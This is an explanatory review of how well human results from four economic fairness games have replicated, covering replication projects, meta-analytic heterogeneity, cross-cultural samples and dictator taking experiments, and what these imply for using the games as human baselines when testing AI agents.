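# How well the human fairness experiments used to test AI have replicated

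## The four games and what replication can show

Economic games are experiments in which people divide real money under fixed rules, usually with an anonymous stranger. Economists and psychologists have used them to study fairness for more than forty years. The rules make selfishness easy to define. A purely selfish player always makes the choice that pays them most, so any other choice needs another explanation.

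Researchers now run the same games with AI agents, which here means programs that make choices on their own, usually built on a language model. They compare the agent's choices with a human baseline, the behaviour of people who played the game earlier, and conclude that the agent is fairer, greedier or more calculating than people. The human results need checking first, because other researchers may run the same game and not see the same behaviour. The behaviour may also appear every time without showing the motive researchers attribute to it.

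### The rules and the selfish prediction

In the dictator game, one player divides money between themselves and a recipient who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would keep all of it, but most people give something. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites an earlier analysis that pooled studies and found an average gift of 28.3% of the money.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who expects this would offer the smallest amount possible. *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) explains that, without this expectation, any split can be an equilibrium. For example, a selfish proposer dividing $10 will offer $5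 if they believe the responder will refuse anything less. The near-zero offer follows only if the proposer realizes that a selfish responder, faced with $1 or nothing, would not carry out that threat. Real proposers offer about 40% on average, and real responders reject about 16% of positive offers.

The third-party punishment game is a dictator game with an onlooker who can pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. In a common version, the dictator starts with 100 points, the recipient with none and the onlooker with 50, and each point the onlooker spends takes 3 from the dictator. If the dictator gives 10 and keeps 90, and the onlooker then spends 10, the dictator ends with 60, the onlooker with 40 and the recipient still with 10. Punishing earns the onlooker nothing, so a selfish onlooker never does it, and a selfish dictator who foresees that gives nothing. Many people in the onlooker's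 role do pay to punish.

The last game is the hidden-payoff game from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Moral wiggle room means features of a situation that let people act selfishly without making it plain that they chose to. The chooser picks option A or B, and a coin flip before the session determines which of two versions of the game applies.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
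|---|---|---|
| Option A | chooser $6, recipient $1 | chooser $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | chooser $5, recipient $5 | chooser $5, recipient $1 |

The chooser sees their own payoffs, which are the same in both versions, and can reveal the recipient's for free or choose without looking. A selfish chooser takes A either way and has no use for the information, but a chooser who cares about the recipient needs it. If the chooser doesn't look, A and B each give the recipient an even chance of $1 or $5, which is $3 on average, so choosing B costs the chooser a dollar and doesn't help the recipient on average. A chooser who looks can take B when interests conflict and A when they agree, so the recipient always gets $5 and the chooser averages $5.50.

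In a comparison condition, the chooser faces the conflict version with all the payoffs visible. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% took the generous option in this condition of the original experiment, but 44% declined to look when the payoffs were hidden. Only about a quarter chose selfishly when the payoffs were visible, as if they had no use for the information, so the avoidance rate (the share who decide without looking) was well above what selfishness would predict.

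Theorists have a standard way of writing down a player who is not purely selfish. In the model of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which Cochard and Flage set out, a player with payoff x who faces someone with payoff y values the outcome at

x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the player minds having less than the other, and β how much the player minds having more. A selfish player has zero for both. Giving away a dollar costs a dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a dictator splits the pie evenly if β is above one half and gives nothing if it is lower. A responder refuses any offer below α/(1 + 2α) of the pie, which for α = 1 and a $10 pie is $3.33. Dictator giving is therefore evidence about β, and rejections are evidence about α. A player can be high on one and low on the other, so there is good reason to distrust any single "fairness"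 score that mixes the games.

### What testers infer

Each game supports a different inference about an agent. The table gives the usual ones, with a rival explanation for each.

| What the agent does | What testers infer | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives money in a dictator game | It cares how the recipient does | A demand effect |
| Offers a fair split in an ultimatum game, but gives little when the other side cannot reject | Its fairness was strategic | Different wording in the two games |
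| Rejects a low ultimatum offer | It will pay to resist unfair treatment | A misreading of the rules |
| Pays to punish a dictator who harmed someone else | It enforces a fairness norm | A demand effect, if punishing is the only thing it can do |
| Is generous with payoffs in view, but does not look when they are hidden and takes the larger sum | It wants to look fair more than to be fair | Inattention, or a default setting that favours not looking |

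A demand effect occurs when participants act on what they think the experimenter wants or is looking for. Someone who is given $10 and invited to share it may well guess that the experiment is about sharing.

The row on ultimatum offers shows why testers use the games together. Spiekermann points out that a proposer who makes an even offer may want to appear fair or may only want to avoid a rejection. Removing the other player's veto removes the second motive. If an agent offers $5 when the other player can reject the offer and nothing when they can't, that is fairly clear evidence that it offered the $5 to avoid rejection.

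That argument depends on a contrast, which is the difference that a change of condition makes. A level is how much of a behaviour occurs in one condition, such as the average share that dictators give. Suppose that in laboratory 1, 70% of choosers are generous when the payoffs are visible and 45% when they are hidden, while in laboratory 2 the figures are 50% and 25%. The levels differ by 20 points between the laboratories, but the contrast is a 25-point drop in both. An agent that goes from 90% to 65% matches neither laboratory's levels but reproduces the human contrast exactly. An agent that stays at 50% in both conditions matches laboratory 2's level for visible payoffs, but hiding the payoffs has no effect on it.

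Many experimental economists put more faith in contrasts. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) argue in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that for most laboratory studies only the direction of a result needs to hold outside the laboratory, because the experiments aim to identify general principles of behaviour. But subtracting one noisy average from another gives a noisier number than either, so a study needs more participants to estimate a contrast precisely. The size of a contrast may also vary from one place to the next.

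### Running a study again

A direct replication repeats the original design as closely as possible in a new study. A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis by other means. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) distinguishes both from a reproduction, in which researchers check whether the original data produce the reported results.

Replications often fall between direct and conceptual. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, kept the payoffs of the hidden-payoff game but changed how people looked. They suspected that even a "free" click takes effort and delays payment, and that people judge a harmful omission more kindly than a harmful act. They therefore had choosers open one of two folders, only one of which showed the recipient's payoffs, so that looking and not looking took equal effort. They also arranged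 the payments so that the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share choosing the generous option fell from 78% with payoffs in view to 22% with payoffs hidden, compared with a fall from 74% to 37% in the original.

Their study also illustrates the importance of statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Half of the 54 students were recipients, and the percentages fit nine choosers in each of the two conditions, with seven generous in one and two in the other. Larson and Capra report a probability of 0.028 for a drop that large if hiding the payoffs made no difference. That figure counts only drops, and a test that allows for a difference in either direction gives 0.057 for the same data, just over the customary cut-off of 0.05. Their result agrees with the original, but nine people per condition are too few to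 show whether the true drop is nearer 56 percentage points or 37.

Suppose, as an illustration, that hiding the payoffs lowers generosity from 60% to 40%. A study with 100 choosers in each condition has about an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 20 in each, the chance is at most one in four, and the result is significant only if the observed drop is around 30 points or more. Small studies that reach significance therefore overstate the true 20-point drop.

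This does harm when the other studies go unpublished. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with striking or significant results to be published more often than studies without them. *Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, describes doctoral students who try to repeat a published finding, get a null result they cannot publish, and suspect they did something wrong. The article also cites a recent project that tried to replicate 164 papers from the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded with about half. A success rate of about half is a sensible starting expectation for a finding when nothing else is known about it, although researchers have run the fairness games far more often than most experiments.

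One failed replication does not disprove a finding, either. According to FORRT, a replication of a true result can fail because of chance, low power, mistakes in running the study, or differences in sample, setting or materials.

### Why a precise average can predict badly

A meta-analysis statistically pools many studies of the same question to estimate an average. The 95% confidence interval around that average shows how precisely it has been estimated. The interval does not show how much the studies differ from one another, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (2025) explains, though readers often take a narrow one to mean that the studies agree.

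That spread is called heterogeneity, which means variation in results between studies beyond what chance would produce. Dictators in one country may give more than dictators in another, and collecting more data won't remove that difference. Many meta-analyses report a statistic called I², but it measures only what share of the observed variation reflects real differences, not how large those differences are. According to *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* (2026), an I² of 90% can occur when all the effects are large or when they range from helpful to harmful.

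The prediction interval is more useful for anyone planning a new test. It is the range in which a new study's result is expected to fall, given how much effects vary between studies. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) defines it more technically as an interval that contains the true effect of a new study under similar conditions in 95% of cases.

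All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe two meta-analyses of dictator games. Every study has 100 dictators, and individual gifts have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

| Invented example | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 6 | 100 |
| Average gift | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of true averages between studies | 0 points | 10 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 28% to 32% | 28% to 32% |
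| 95% prediction interval | 28% to 32% | 10% to 50% |

A single study of 100 people has a chance error of 25/√100, or 2.5 points. In pool A the studies differ only by chance, so the error of the average is 2.5/√6, about 1 point. In pool B the studies' true results also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the error of the average is √(10² + 2.5²)/√100, which is also about 1 point. Both pools therefore have the same confidence interval, roughly 30 ± 2. The prediction interval also accounts for the real differences between studies. For pool B it is roughly 30 ± 2 × √(10² + 1²), or 10% to 50%, and the new study's own chance error would widen it slightly.

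In pool B, fewer than one in six new studies would produce a result between 28% and 32%. Another 900 studies of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval to within one percentage point of 30% but leave the prediction interval unchanged.

Suppose that an AI agent gives 45%. Compared with pool A, it is more generous than people are, but pool B suggests that an ordinary group of human volunteers might well give 45% too. For pool B, a tester who looked only at the confidence interval would report a difference between the AI and humans that another human sample could also have shown. Even these intervals deserve caution when there are few studies, and *Random effects meta‐analysis* recommends calculating them by more than one method if heterogeneity is large.

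Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, pooled 14 studies of the hidden-payoff game and found that 1,492 of 3,332 choosers, or 45%, did not look at the hidden payoff. This is within a point of the 44% in the original study. If all those people formed one sample, the margin of error would be under two points, but the rates in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%.

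### A result that recurs and an interpretation that is correct

FORRT warns users of its records that replicating a result shows only that the result appeared again, and does not confirm the original explanation. For example, Güth and Kocher consider the even split in the ultimatum game an extremely robust result, but they leave open whether proposers offer it because they care about fairness or because they expect responders to refuse anything less.

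The hidden-payoff game has the same problem to a greater degree. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, reproduced the behaviour in four studies. They then ran the game with a third person receiving the chooser's payoff, so that the chooser had no selfishness to hide, and many choosers still did not look at the hidden payoff. They estimate that image concern (the wish to look fair, as distinct from the wish that others do well) accounts for less than half as much of the avoidance as the usual method implies. An AI tester who copies the design is therefore using a behaviour that replicates well in people but whose explanation is disputed.

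Anyone can look up part of a study's replication record on FORRT's public search page, *Has this study been replicated?*. A search by title, author or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) returns the replications and reproductions on file, with the passage each outcome label comes from. The page covers more than 4,400 findings. FORRT's entry on *Dictator games* lists one reanalysis of a well-known meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, which upheld the work except on games where the dictator may also take money from the recipient.

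Weinerova and colleagues, who help build the FORRT database, call it neither comprehensive nor representative. Its entry on *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, the 1982 paper that reported the first ultimatum experiment, lists one replication, from 2010. Researchers have published thousands of ultimatum games and variations since 1982, but most of them never called their work a replication.

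## Three views of how far the human results can be trusted

Researchers seldom label their dictator and ultimatum games as replications, so the debate over how far to trust the results has relied on broader evidence. The economist Colin Camerer and his co-authors cite their finding that most of the laboratory economics results they retested replicated. The economists Steven Levitt and John List accept that people are generous in the laboratory, but attribute much of that generosity to the laboratory setting. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, behavioural scientists then at the University of British Columbia, doubt that results from students in rich Western countries describe people in general.

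### Camerer: laboratory results mostly recur

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments that two leading economics journals had published between 2011 and 2014. They picked the most important significant finding in each paper, posted their analysis plans in advance and recruited enough participants to give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 experiments (61%) gave a significant effect in the same direction. If every original result had been true and accurately measured, about 92% would have been expected to. The new effects averaged 66% of the original size. In Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016), Camerer counted four clear failures and three near misses among the other seven.

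Camerer and his co-authors considered this a fairly good result. A similar project in psychology had confirmed only 36% of 97 significant findings, and two attempts to reproduce published macroeconomic results from the original data had succeeded for only 13% and 23%. The team concluded that laboratory experiments are at least as robust as other empirical economics. They credited experimental economists' practice of paying participants real money and not deceiving them, and the field's early success in persuading journals to print the instructions, and sometimes the data, so that others could run the same experiment.

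Both habits apply to the fairness games, whose rules are also short enough to copy easily. The project's other findings are also encouraging for these games. Results with large samples and small p-values were the most likely to replicate, and only one of the eight original findings with a p-value below 0.01 failed. Thousands of people have given money in dictator games, so 61% is too low a figure for the finding that dictators give at all. It may be about right for a contrast that rests on one small study. None of the 18 experiments was a standard version of the four fairness games, so the project gives a starting expectation for them but no direct evidence.

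Later projects have lowered that expectation. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the 164-paper project that Weinerova and colleagues mention, found that about half of the papers replicated and that the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates in economics, psychology and business were all between 42.5% and 49%, so economics had largely lost its advantage, although its 24 papers were not limited to laboratory experiments. The 2016 figure was also imprecise, since 11 successes out of 18 give a 95% interval of about 39% to 80%.

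Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, put the success rate across all the large projects at about 50%, with effects about half their original size. They concede that the 2016 project was too small because it did not fully allow for how inflated published effects are. They now recommend that replications have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half to two-thirds as large as the original. If the original result only just reached significance, that takes six to ten times as many participants.

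Once a finding has good replications of its own, they should quickly replace a starting expectation of about half. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate from the psychology project that one successful replication raised the median probability that a hypothesis was true from 56% to 98%, and one failure lowered it to 6%. They also warn that a direct replication repeats any bias in the original design. This warning matters more for the fairness games, because a design that misleads researchers about people's motives will do so each time someone runs it.

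### A warning from honesty research

In experiments on honesty, as in the fairness games, participants make private choices for small sums, and researchers infer how much people care about behaving well. In a much-cited 2008 study by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, participants searched number grids for pairs that add up to 10 and reported their own scores, with a chance of payment for each grid solved. Those who had first listed books they read at school claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, while those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77, which suggested that a moral reminder reduces cheating.

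Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories using a protocol the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students from 19 of the laboratories. Students with a chance to cheat claimed an average of 0.11 more grids after recalling the Ten Commandments than after recalling books, with a confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. This rules out anything close to the original drop of 1.45.

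The evidence in the wider field of dishonesty research looks poor too. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) collected 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that exact repeats of the statistically significant ones would succeed about 38% of the time. Some honesty findings have replicated, but journals have also retracted articles amid allegations of fraud.

This record matters most for moral wiggle room. Mazar and her co-authors thought that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking well of themselves, and Dana, Weber and Kuang gave a similar account of people who choose not to look at the hidden payoffs. The failed replication doesn't refute that account, but it is a good reason not to accept it on the basis of small studies.

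### Levitt and List: the laboratory inflates generosity

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, write the value that a player places on an action a as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the value of the money. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on the stakes v, the strength of the social norm n against the action, and the scrutiny s of the player. In Fehr and Schmidt's model only the two players' payoffs matter, so the same payoffs always lead to the same choice. In this model, the same person facing the same payoffs can act differently when someone is watching. Laboratory participants know that the experimenter records what they do, and the sums are usually small. If this model is right, a tester who estimates α and β from laboratory choices is partly measuring the effect of being watched.

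List's experiments with sports-card dealers are their best evidence. The dealers played a gift exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then decides what quality to supply. In the laboratory, dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, although no rule required it, and they did the same when the goods were real baseball cards. List then sent buyers to dealers on the floor of a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, price and quality were almost unrelated unless the buyer could have the card graded and might come back. Many of the dealers took part in both settings.

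This also challenges Kessler and Vesterlund's defence of the laboratory, that only the direction of a result has to carry over, because the effect nearly disappeared in the card market. But driving a hard bargain is normal at a card show, so the norm n probably differed as well as the level of scrutiny, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Levitt and List also cite a comparison of the same people's donations inside and outside the laboratory. People who had never given to the charities gave them 60% of their money in the experiment. Another concern is that giving depends on the options offered. Dictators gave little in experiments by List and by Nicholas Bardsley that also let them take money from the recipient. The psychologists Eric Pedersen, Robert Kurzban and Michael McCullough similarly argue that features of the usual design produce much of the punishment in the third-party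 punishment game.

Levitt and List say that people do have social preferences, and they think the laboratory can understate these as well as overstate them, since people are kinder to family and friends than to anonymous strangers. But they argue that the amount of generosity in a game is a poor guide to the amount elsewhere. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Omar Al-Ubaydli and List's reply to Camerer, is more cautious. It concludes that nobody can settle how well laboratory results carry over until researchers run more field experiments that bridge the two settings.

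### Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan: there is no single human number

Most participants in behavioural research come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) calls WEIRD. The paper cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. It argues that such a narrow sample is a problem because people behave differently across societies and Western students are not close to the human average.

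One of their examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. If even judgments of length vary this much between societies, researchers can't assume that fairness towards strangers is the same everywhere. When Henrich and others ran the ultimatum game and related games in 23 small-scale societies, results from industrialized countries fell at or near one end of the range.

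Henrich and his co-authors illustrate the danger of relying on data from students with an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game. Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund found that their model matched student behaviour only when players could know each other's past conduct, and concluded that people had evolved a sense of fairness in a world where reputation counts. Henrich and his co-authors argue that if all the data had come from the Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon who make low offers, the simpler model would have fitted and the modellers would have seen no need to include reputation. Henrich and his co-authors suspect that games with students measure a particular set of norms for dealing with money and strangers, which grew up alongside markets and large societies. They still expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology.

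In their reply, *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accept that the samples are too narrow but question what the differences between societies mean. The games hand people free money to share with someone they know nothing about, which never happens in ordinary life, so players must guess whose money it is. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt whales together, may see it as joint property and share it generously, while the Tsimane, who farm on their own, may see it as theirs to keep. Baumard and Sperber propose giving both groups the same detailed background, including where the money came from and how the players are related, and checking whether they then weigh rights, contributions and social ties in the same way.

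Whichever side is right, the average gift in a bare dictator game would differ between societies, so a tester could not use one level of giving as the standard for everybody. But if Baumard and Sperber are right, a contrast could still hold across societies, such as people giving more to someone who helped earn the money.

### Where the views part

Someone could accept parts of all three positions. Western students may reliably give money in dictator games, give more than they would if no one were watching, and give a different amount from people elsewhere. The disagreement matters when a tester draws a conclusion from a particular game.

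Researchers disagree about whether a gift in the dictator game shows concern for the recipient or a reluctance to pick the meanest option on the list. Letting dictators take money as well as give it is a good test. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator with β above one half prefers the even split to any less equal one, so adding less equal options should make no difference, as long as both players start with the same sums as before. If gifts come from a taste for equality, about as many dictators should give when taking is possible. If many stop giving, much of the original giving depended on which options were available.

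For the ultimatum game, Levitt and List suspect that people bring habits from everyday dealings, where accepting a bad deal invites another, into a game they will play only once. Large stakes help separate this view from the Fehr and Schmidt model, in which the threshold for refusing an offer is a fixed share of the total. Under that model, someone who refuses less than a third of $10 should also refuse less than a third of $10,000. If people refuse less often as the sums grow, money is outweighing their objection to unfairness, as Levitt and List would expect, and a rejection rate from a $10 game is a baseline only for games of about that size.

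Onlookers in third-party punishment experiments may punish because they object to the unfairness, or because the experiment offers them little else to do. Better evidence would come from onlookers who have other ways to spend their money and who react to a split that has actually happened. Many studies instead use the strategy method, in which players say in advance how they would respond to every possible split. Being asked this may itself suggest to them that some splits deserve punishment.

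We need evidence on both the behaviour and the motive in the hidden-payoff game. By the standard of Holzmeister and colleagues, a replication should be able to detect a fall in generosity half as large as the original one. That requires roughly 140 choosers in each condition, far more than Larson and Capra had. The best evidence on the motive comes from versions like Exley and Kessler's, in which the chooser has no selfish choice to excuse.

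Human results may vary too much between studies to give a single number to compare an AI agent with. To find out, researchers would need samples from many countries, ideally with the same instructions and comparable stakes, and a prediction interval for the next sample. A narrow interval would mean that such a number exists. The difference between two conditions can have a narrow interval even if the average in each condition does not, so testers should ask for a prediction interval for both the difference and the averages.

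None of the three camps was writing about machines, and a human result that survives every test above might still be the wrong standard for an AI agent. A language model's training text may include the published averages, so testers learn little when an agent built on the model matches them. They would learn more if the agent's choices shifted as people's do when the experimenter removes the veto, adds an option to take or hides the payoffs, especially in versions that nobody has published. Testers would also need to show that an agent's choices in the games predict what it does when it divides a real budget or negotiates for a user. Levitt and List found little evidence of such consistency even in people.

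## How much people give in dictator games

Most people give something in the dictator game, but researchers disagree about whether they give because they prefer to share or because of the options the game offers. Some people who give might stop if they could also take money from the other player.

### The first experiments and the pooled average

Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published the first dictator game in 1986. A student could split $20 evenly with another student or keep $18 and leave $2, and three-quarters chose the even split. With only two options, the experiment couldn't show how much people want to give. Robert Forsythe and his co-authors (1994) let dictators choose among many divisions of real money, to help understand why proposers in the ultimatum game make generous offers. Their dictators gave about 20% on average, less than proposers offer. About a third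 kept everything and about a fifth split the money evenly. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) cites a survey by Colin Camerer that found similar results in later experiments, with more than 60% of dictators usually giving something.

The pooled average of 28.3% comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 131 papers. The average describes few real players, because 36% of the dictators in Engel's data gave nothing. If each dictator had $10, the other 64% must have given $4.42 each on average for the overall average to be $2.83.

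Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson (2021), in *Are women more generous than men?*, collected the raw data for nearly 12,000 dictators who could give to an anonymous person. The average share given is 28.2%, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, and gifts cluster at nothing and at half. An AI agent that gave 28% every time would match the human average, but very few people give that amount. A tester learns more by checking how often the agent gives nothing and how often it gives half than by comparing averages.

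Fehr and Schmidt's model roughly predicts the two clusters, but it doesn't explain well why some people give a fifth or a third. Someone whose β is exactly one half would be indifferent between all gifts up to an even split, but there is no reason to expect many people to have exactly that value.

Averaged over many studies, the share people give is steady. The papers that Bilén and colleagues pooled date from about 2014 on average, while Engel's data stop in 2010, and the two averages differ by a tenth of a percentage point. *Taking games* (Flage, 2024) found that people gave an average of 27.5% in the ordinary dictator games it used as a comparison group.

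### Differences between studies

In *Incentivization matters*, Grech, Nax and Soos (2022) checked Engel's data against the original papers and corrected 286 of the 445 standard errors in the main analysis, along with 10 averages. The most common mistake was entering a study's standard deviation as its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of participants, so this mistake makes a study of 100 people look ten times less precise than it is. Because meta-analyses give more weight to precise studies, a study with this mistake counts for much less than it should. Most of Engel's conclusions still held after the corrections.

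Engel had also coded features of each experiment, such as who took part and where the money came from. In the corrected data, these features account for about half of the differences between treatments. Students gave about 12 percentage points less than other adults. Dictators who had earned the money gave 17 points less than those who had been given it. Recipients who had earned the money got 13 points more, as did recipients whom the experimenter presented as deserving. These comparisons are between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain any of them, but the gaps are large next to an average of 28%.

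Grech and colleagues also coded how experiments assign roles, which Engel had not. In the standard design, half the participants are dictators and the other half make no decisions. In some experiments everyone plays both roles, giving to one person and receiving from another. In others everyone decides as a dictator, and a random draw then determines whose decisions count. Giving was about 5 points lower when everyone played both roles. The difference depends on how much a gift is worth to the recipient. When the experimenter doubles each gift, the estimates imply that people who play both roles give slightly more than ordinary dictators.

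This matters when someone copies the game for an AI agent, because the three designs look almost identical in a short description. An agent that expects a gift from a third party while deciding how much to give is in a different position from an ordinary dictator, so the 28% average is the wrong comparison for it. Grech and colleagues warn that several well-known claims about group differences may result from the same mistake. One influential paper, for example, compared members of an American elite who played both roles with ordinary people who played only one.

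### Letting dictators take money

List's experiment is the most direct test of whether giving reflects a stable preference. In 2005, List recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland, gave each player $5, and gave the dictator another $5. In the baseline version, the dictator could pass on any part of the extra $5 in steps of 50 cents. A second version also let the dictator take $1 from the recipient, and a third let the dictator take up to $5.

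In the baseline, 17 of 24 dictators (71%) gave something, and the average gift was about 27% of the extra money. When dictators could also take $1, 16 of 46 (35%) gave. When they could take up to $5, only 5 of 50 (10%) gave, and the median dictator took $4.50. Because the baseline group was small, the true share of givers in the baseline could be from about 51% to 85%, but 10% is far below that range. Nicholas Bardsley had already found a similar pattern when dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two.

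The finding is hard to explain with any theory in which people care only about who ends up with what. Under such a theory, someone who gives $2 when they could have given nothing prefers giving $2 to giving nothing. If they also get the chance to take $1, they may prefer to take it, but they should never switch to giving nothing. The Fehr and Schmidt model makes the stronger prediction that givers keep giving the same amount, so the share of givers should have stayed at 71%.

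List's explanation is that dictators in the ordinary game feel they are expected to give. A person in authority has just handed them money and asked whether they want to share it, so giving nothing looks entirely selfish. When they can also take money from the other player, dictators who neither give nor take can feel reasonably decent. In Levitt and List's model, adding this option changes the moral cost M but not the money W.

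But many of List's dictators who could take money took less than the maximum. In a fourth version, both players first spent 30 minutes sorting mail for a charity fundraiser, which earned the dictator $10 and the recipient $5. The dictator could again take up to $5, but only 13 of 47 took anything. Two-thirds neither took nor gave, and three people gave. So dictators who rarely give to a stranger may still be unwilling to take what the stranger has worked for. An ordinary dictator game cannot detect this reluctance, because it doesn't let dictators take money.

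### The taking result outside Maryland

One objection to List's reading is that students don't know whose money it is. Being told they may take $5 could suggest to them that the whole sum is rightfully theirs. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues tested this objection in *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2012) with 430 Danish dictators aged 21 and over. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited randomly chosen adults by letter, and participants played online. The experimenters could not link decisions to names.

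In the two plain versions, each pair had 300 kroner (about $50), with 200 provisionally going to the dictator and 100 to the recipient. In one version, the dictator could give the recipient up to 100 kroner. In the other, the dictator could also take up to 100. In the two work versions, both players first counted orange cells in a grid, and each earned 150 kroner for 12 correct answers. Since both did the same work for the same pay, neither had reason to feel entitled to the other's earnings.

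Letting dictators take money from the other player lowered the share of givers from 74% to 34% when the money was free, and from 71% to 36% when both players had earned it. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that doubt about ownership cannot explain the effect, but their data show only that it can't explain all of it. The drop was 5 points smaller when the money was earned, with a standard error of 9, so the true difference could be as large as 23 points, about half of the 40-point drop with free money. The drop was similar for men and women, older and younger people, and people with more and less education.

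In the most direct recent replication, *Dictator giving and taking*, Drouvelis (2023) ran List's first three versions with 165 dictators at the University of Botswana in late 2019. English is an official language there, so Drouvelis could use List's instructions unchanged. Both players received 10 pula, and the dictator received another 10. Depending on the version, the dictator could take nothing, 1 pula or up to 10 pula from the other player. In the baseline, where they could not take money, 92% of dictators gave some, compared with 64% in each of the two versions that allowed taking.

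| Experiment | Dictators without / with taking | Gave, no taking allowed | Gave, taking allowed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, American students | 24 / 50 | 71% | 10% | 61 points |
| Cappelen and colleagues, Danish adults, free money | 111 / 109 | 74% | 34% | 40 points |
| Cappelen and colleagues, Danish adults, earned money | 106 / 104 | 71% | 36% | 35 points |
| Drouvelis, Botswanan students | 53 / 59 | 92% | 64% | 28 points |

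The table uses the versions in which dictators could take the most. The drop appears every time, which is good evidence that the effect is real, but its size varies by a factor of two. Drouvelis estimates that allowing taking reduced the average gift by 52 percentage points in Maryland and 26 in Botswana, so the replication found an effect half the original size, as replications commonly do. The Maryland figure is probably about two points too high, because Drouvelis reports an average gift of 9 cents in List's $1 version, but the average in List's own table is 33 cents.

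The Botswana experiment is also the best test of whether adding an option makes people choose one they would otherwise have turned down. In the baseline, 4 of 53 dictators gave nothing. Among another 53 who could also take one pula, about 14 gave nothing and only around five took the pula. Dictators were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the groups should have had similar preferences. Under any theory based only on final payoffs, adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. This result is stronger evidence against such theories than the fall in giving alone, because people who start taking might have wanted to take all along.

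Drouvelis also calculates how much a positive result should raise confidence that the effect exists. If the hypothesis had a 55% chance of being true beforehand, a significant result from a test with 80% power raises that chance to 95%. If fifty teams had tested the same idea and only one reported success, the chance would be 57%, because one team in fifty could easily succeed by luck. Bardsley, List, Cappelen and colleagues, and Drouvelis all found an effect in the same direction, so luck is not a plausible explanation here.

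A proper prediction interval for the ordinary game needs the standard deviation of the true averages between studies, which the headline figures from Engel's meta-analysis don't include. The experiments above give a crude estimate. With no taking allowed, dictators gave an average of 27% in Maryland, 29% in Denmark and 45% in Botswana, and about 20% in the experiment by Forsythe and his co-authors. The standard deviation of those four averages is about 11 points. If that is typical, the average in a new study would usually be within about 21 points of Engel's, or between 7% and 50%. Four studies are far too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and Drouvelis chose Botswana partly because it differs from the usual settings. Even so, an AI agent giving 40% would be well inside this rough interval.

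### Why the pooled data missed the effect

Engel's meta-analysis should have detected an effect this large, but it estimated that a taking option raised giving by about 7 points, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and Ortmann (2012), in *A reproduction and replication of Engel's meta-study of dictator game experiments*, re-ran the analysis on Engel's data and then repeated it with data they had coded themselves. Most of the results held. The main exception was the taking option, and they traced the disagreement to how researchers define the variables and how consistently they code the studies. Their published comment, *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (2013), reports that taking options significantly reduce giving, by an amount large enough to matter.

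When Grech and colleagues fixed the errors in Engel's dataset, the estimate changed from an increase of 7 points to a decrease of 6. The new estimate is still not statistically significant, so the correction is less secure than it sounds. The pooled estimates now point in the same direction as the experimental results but are much smaller. The experiments deserve more weight because each one randomly assigned people to versions that differed only in the options, whereas a pooled regression compares treatments from studies with different researchers and participants.

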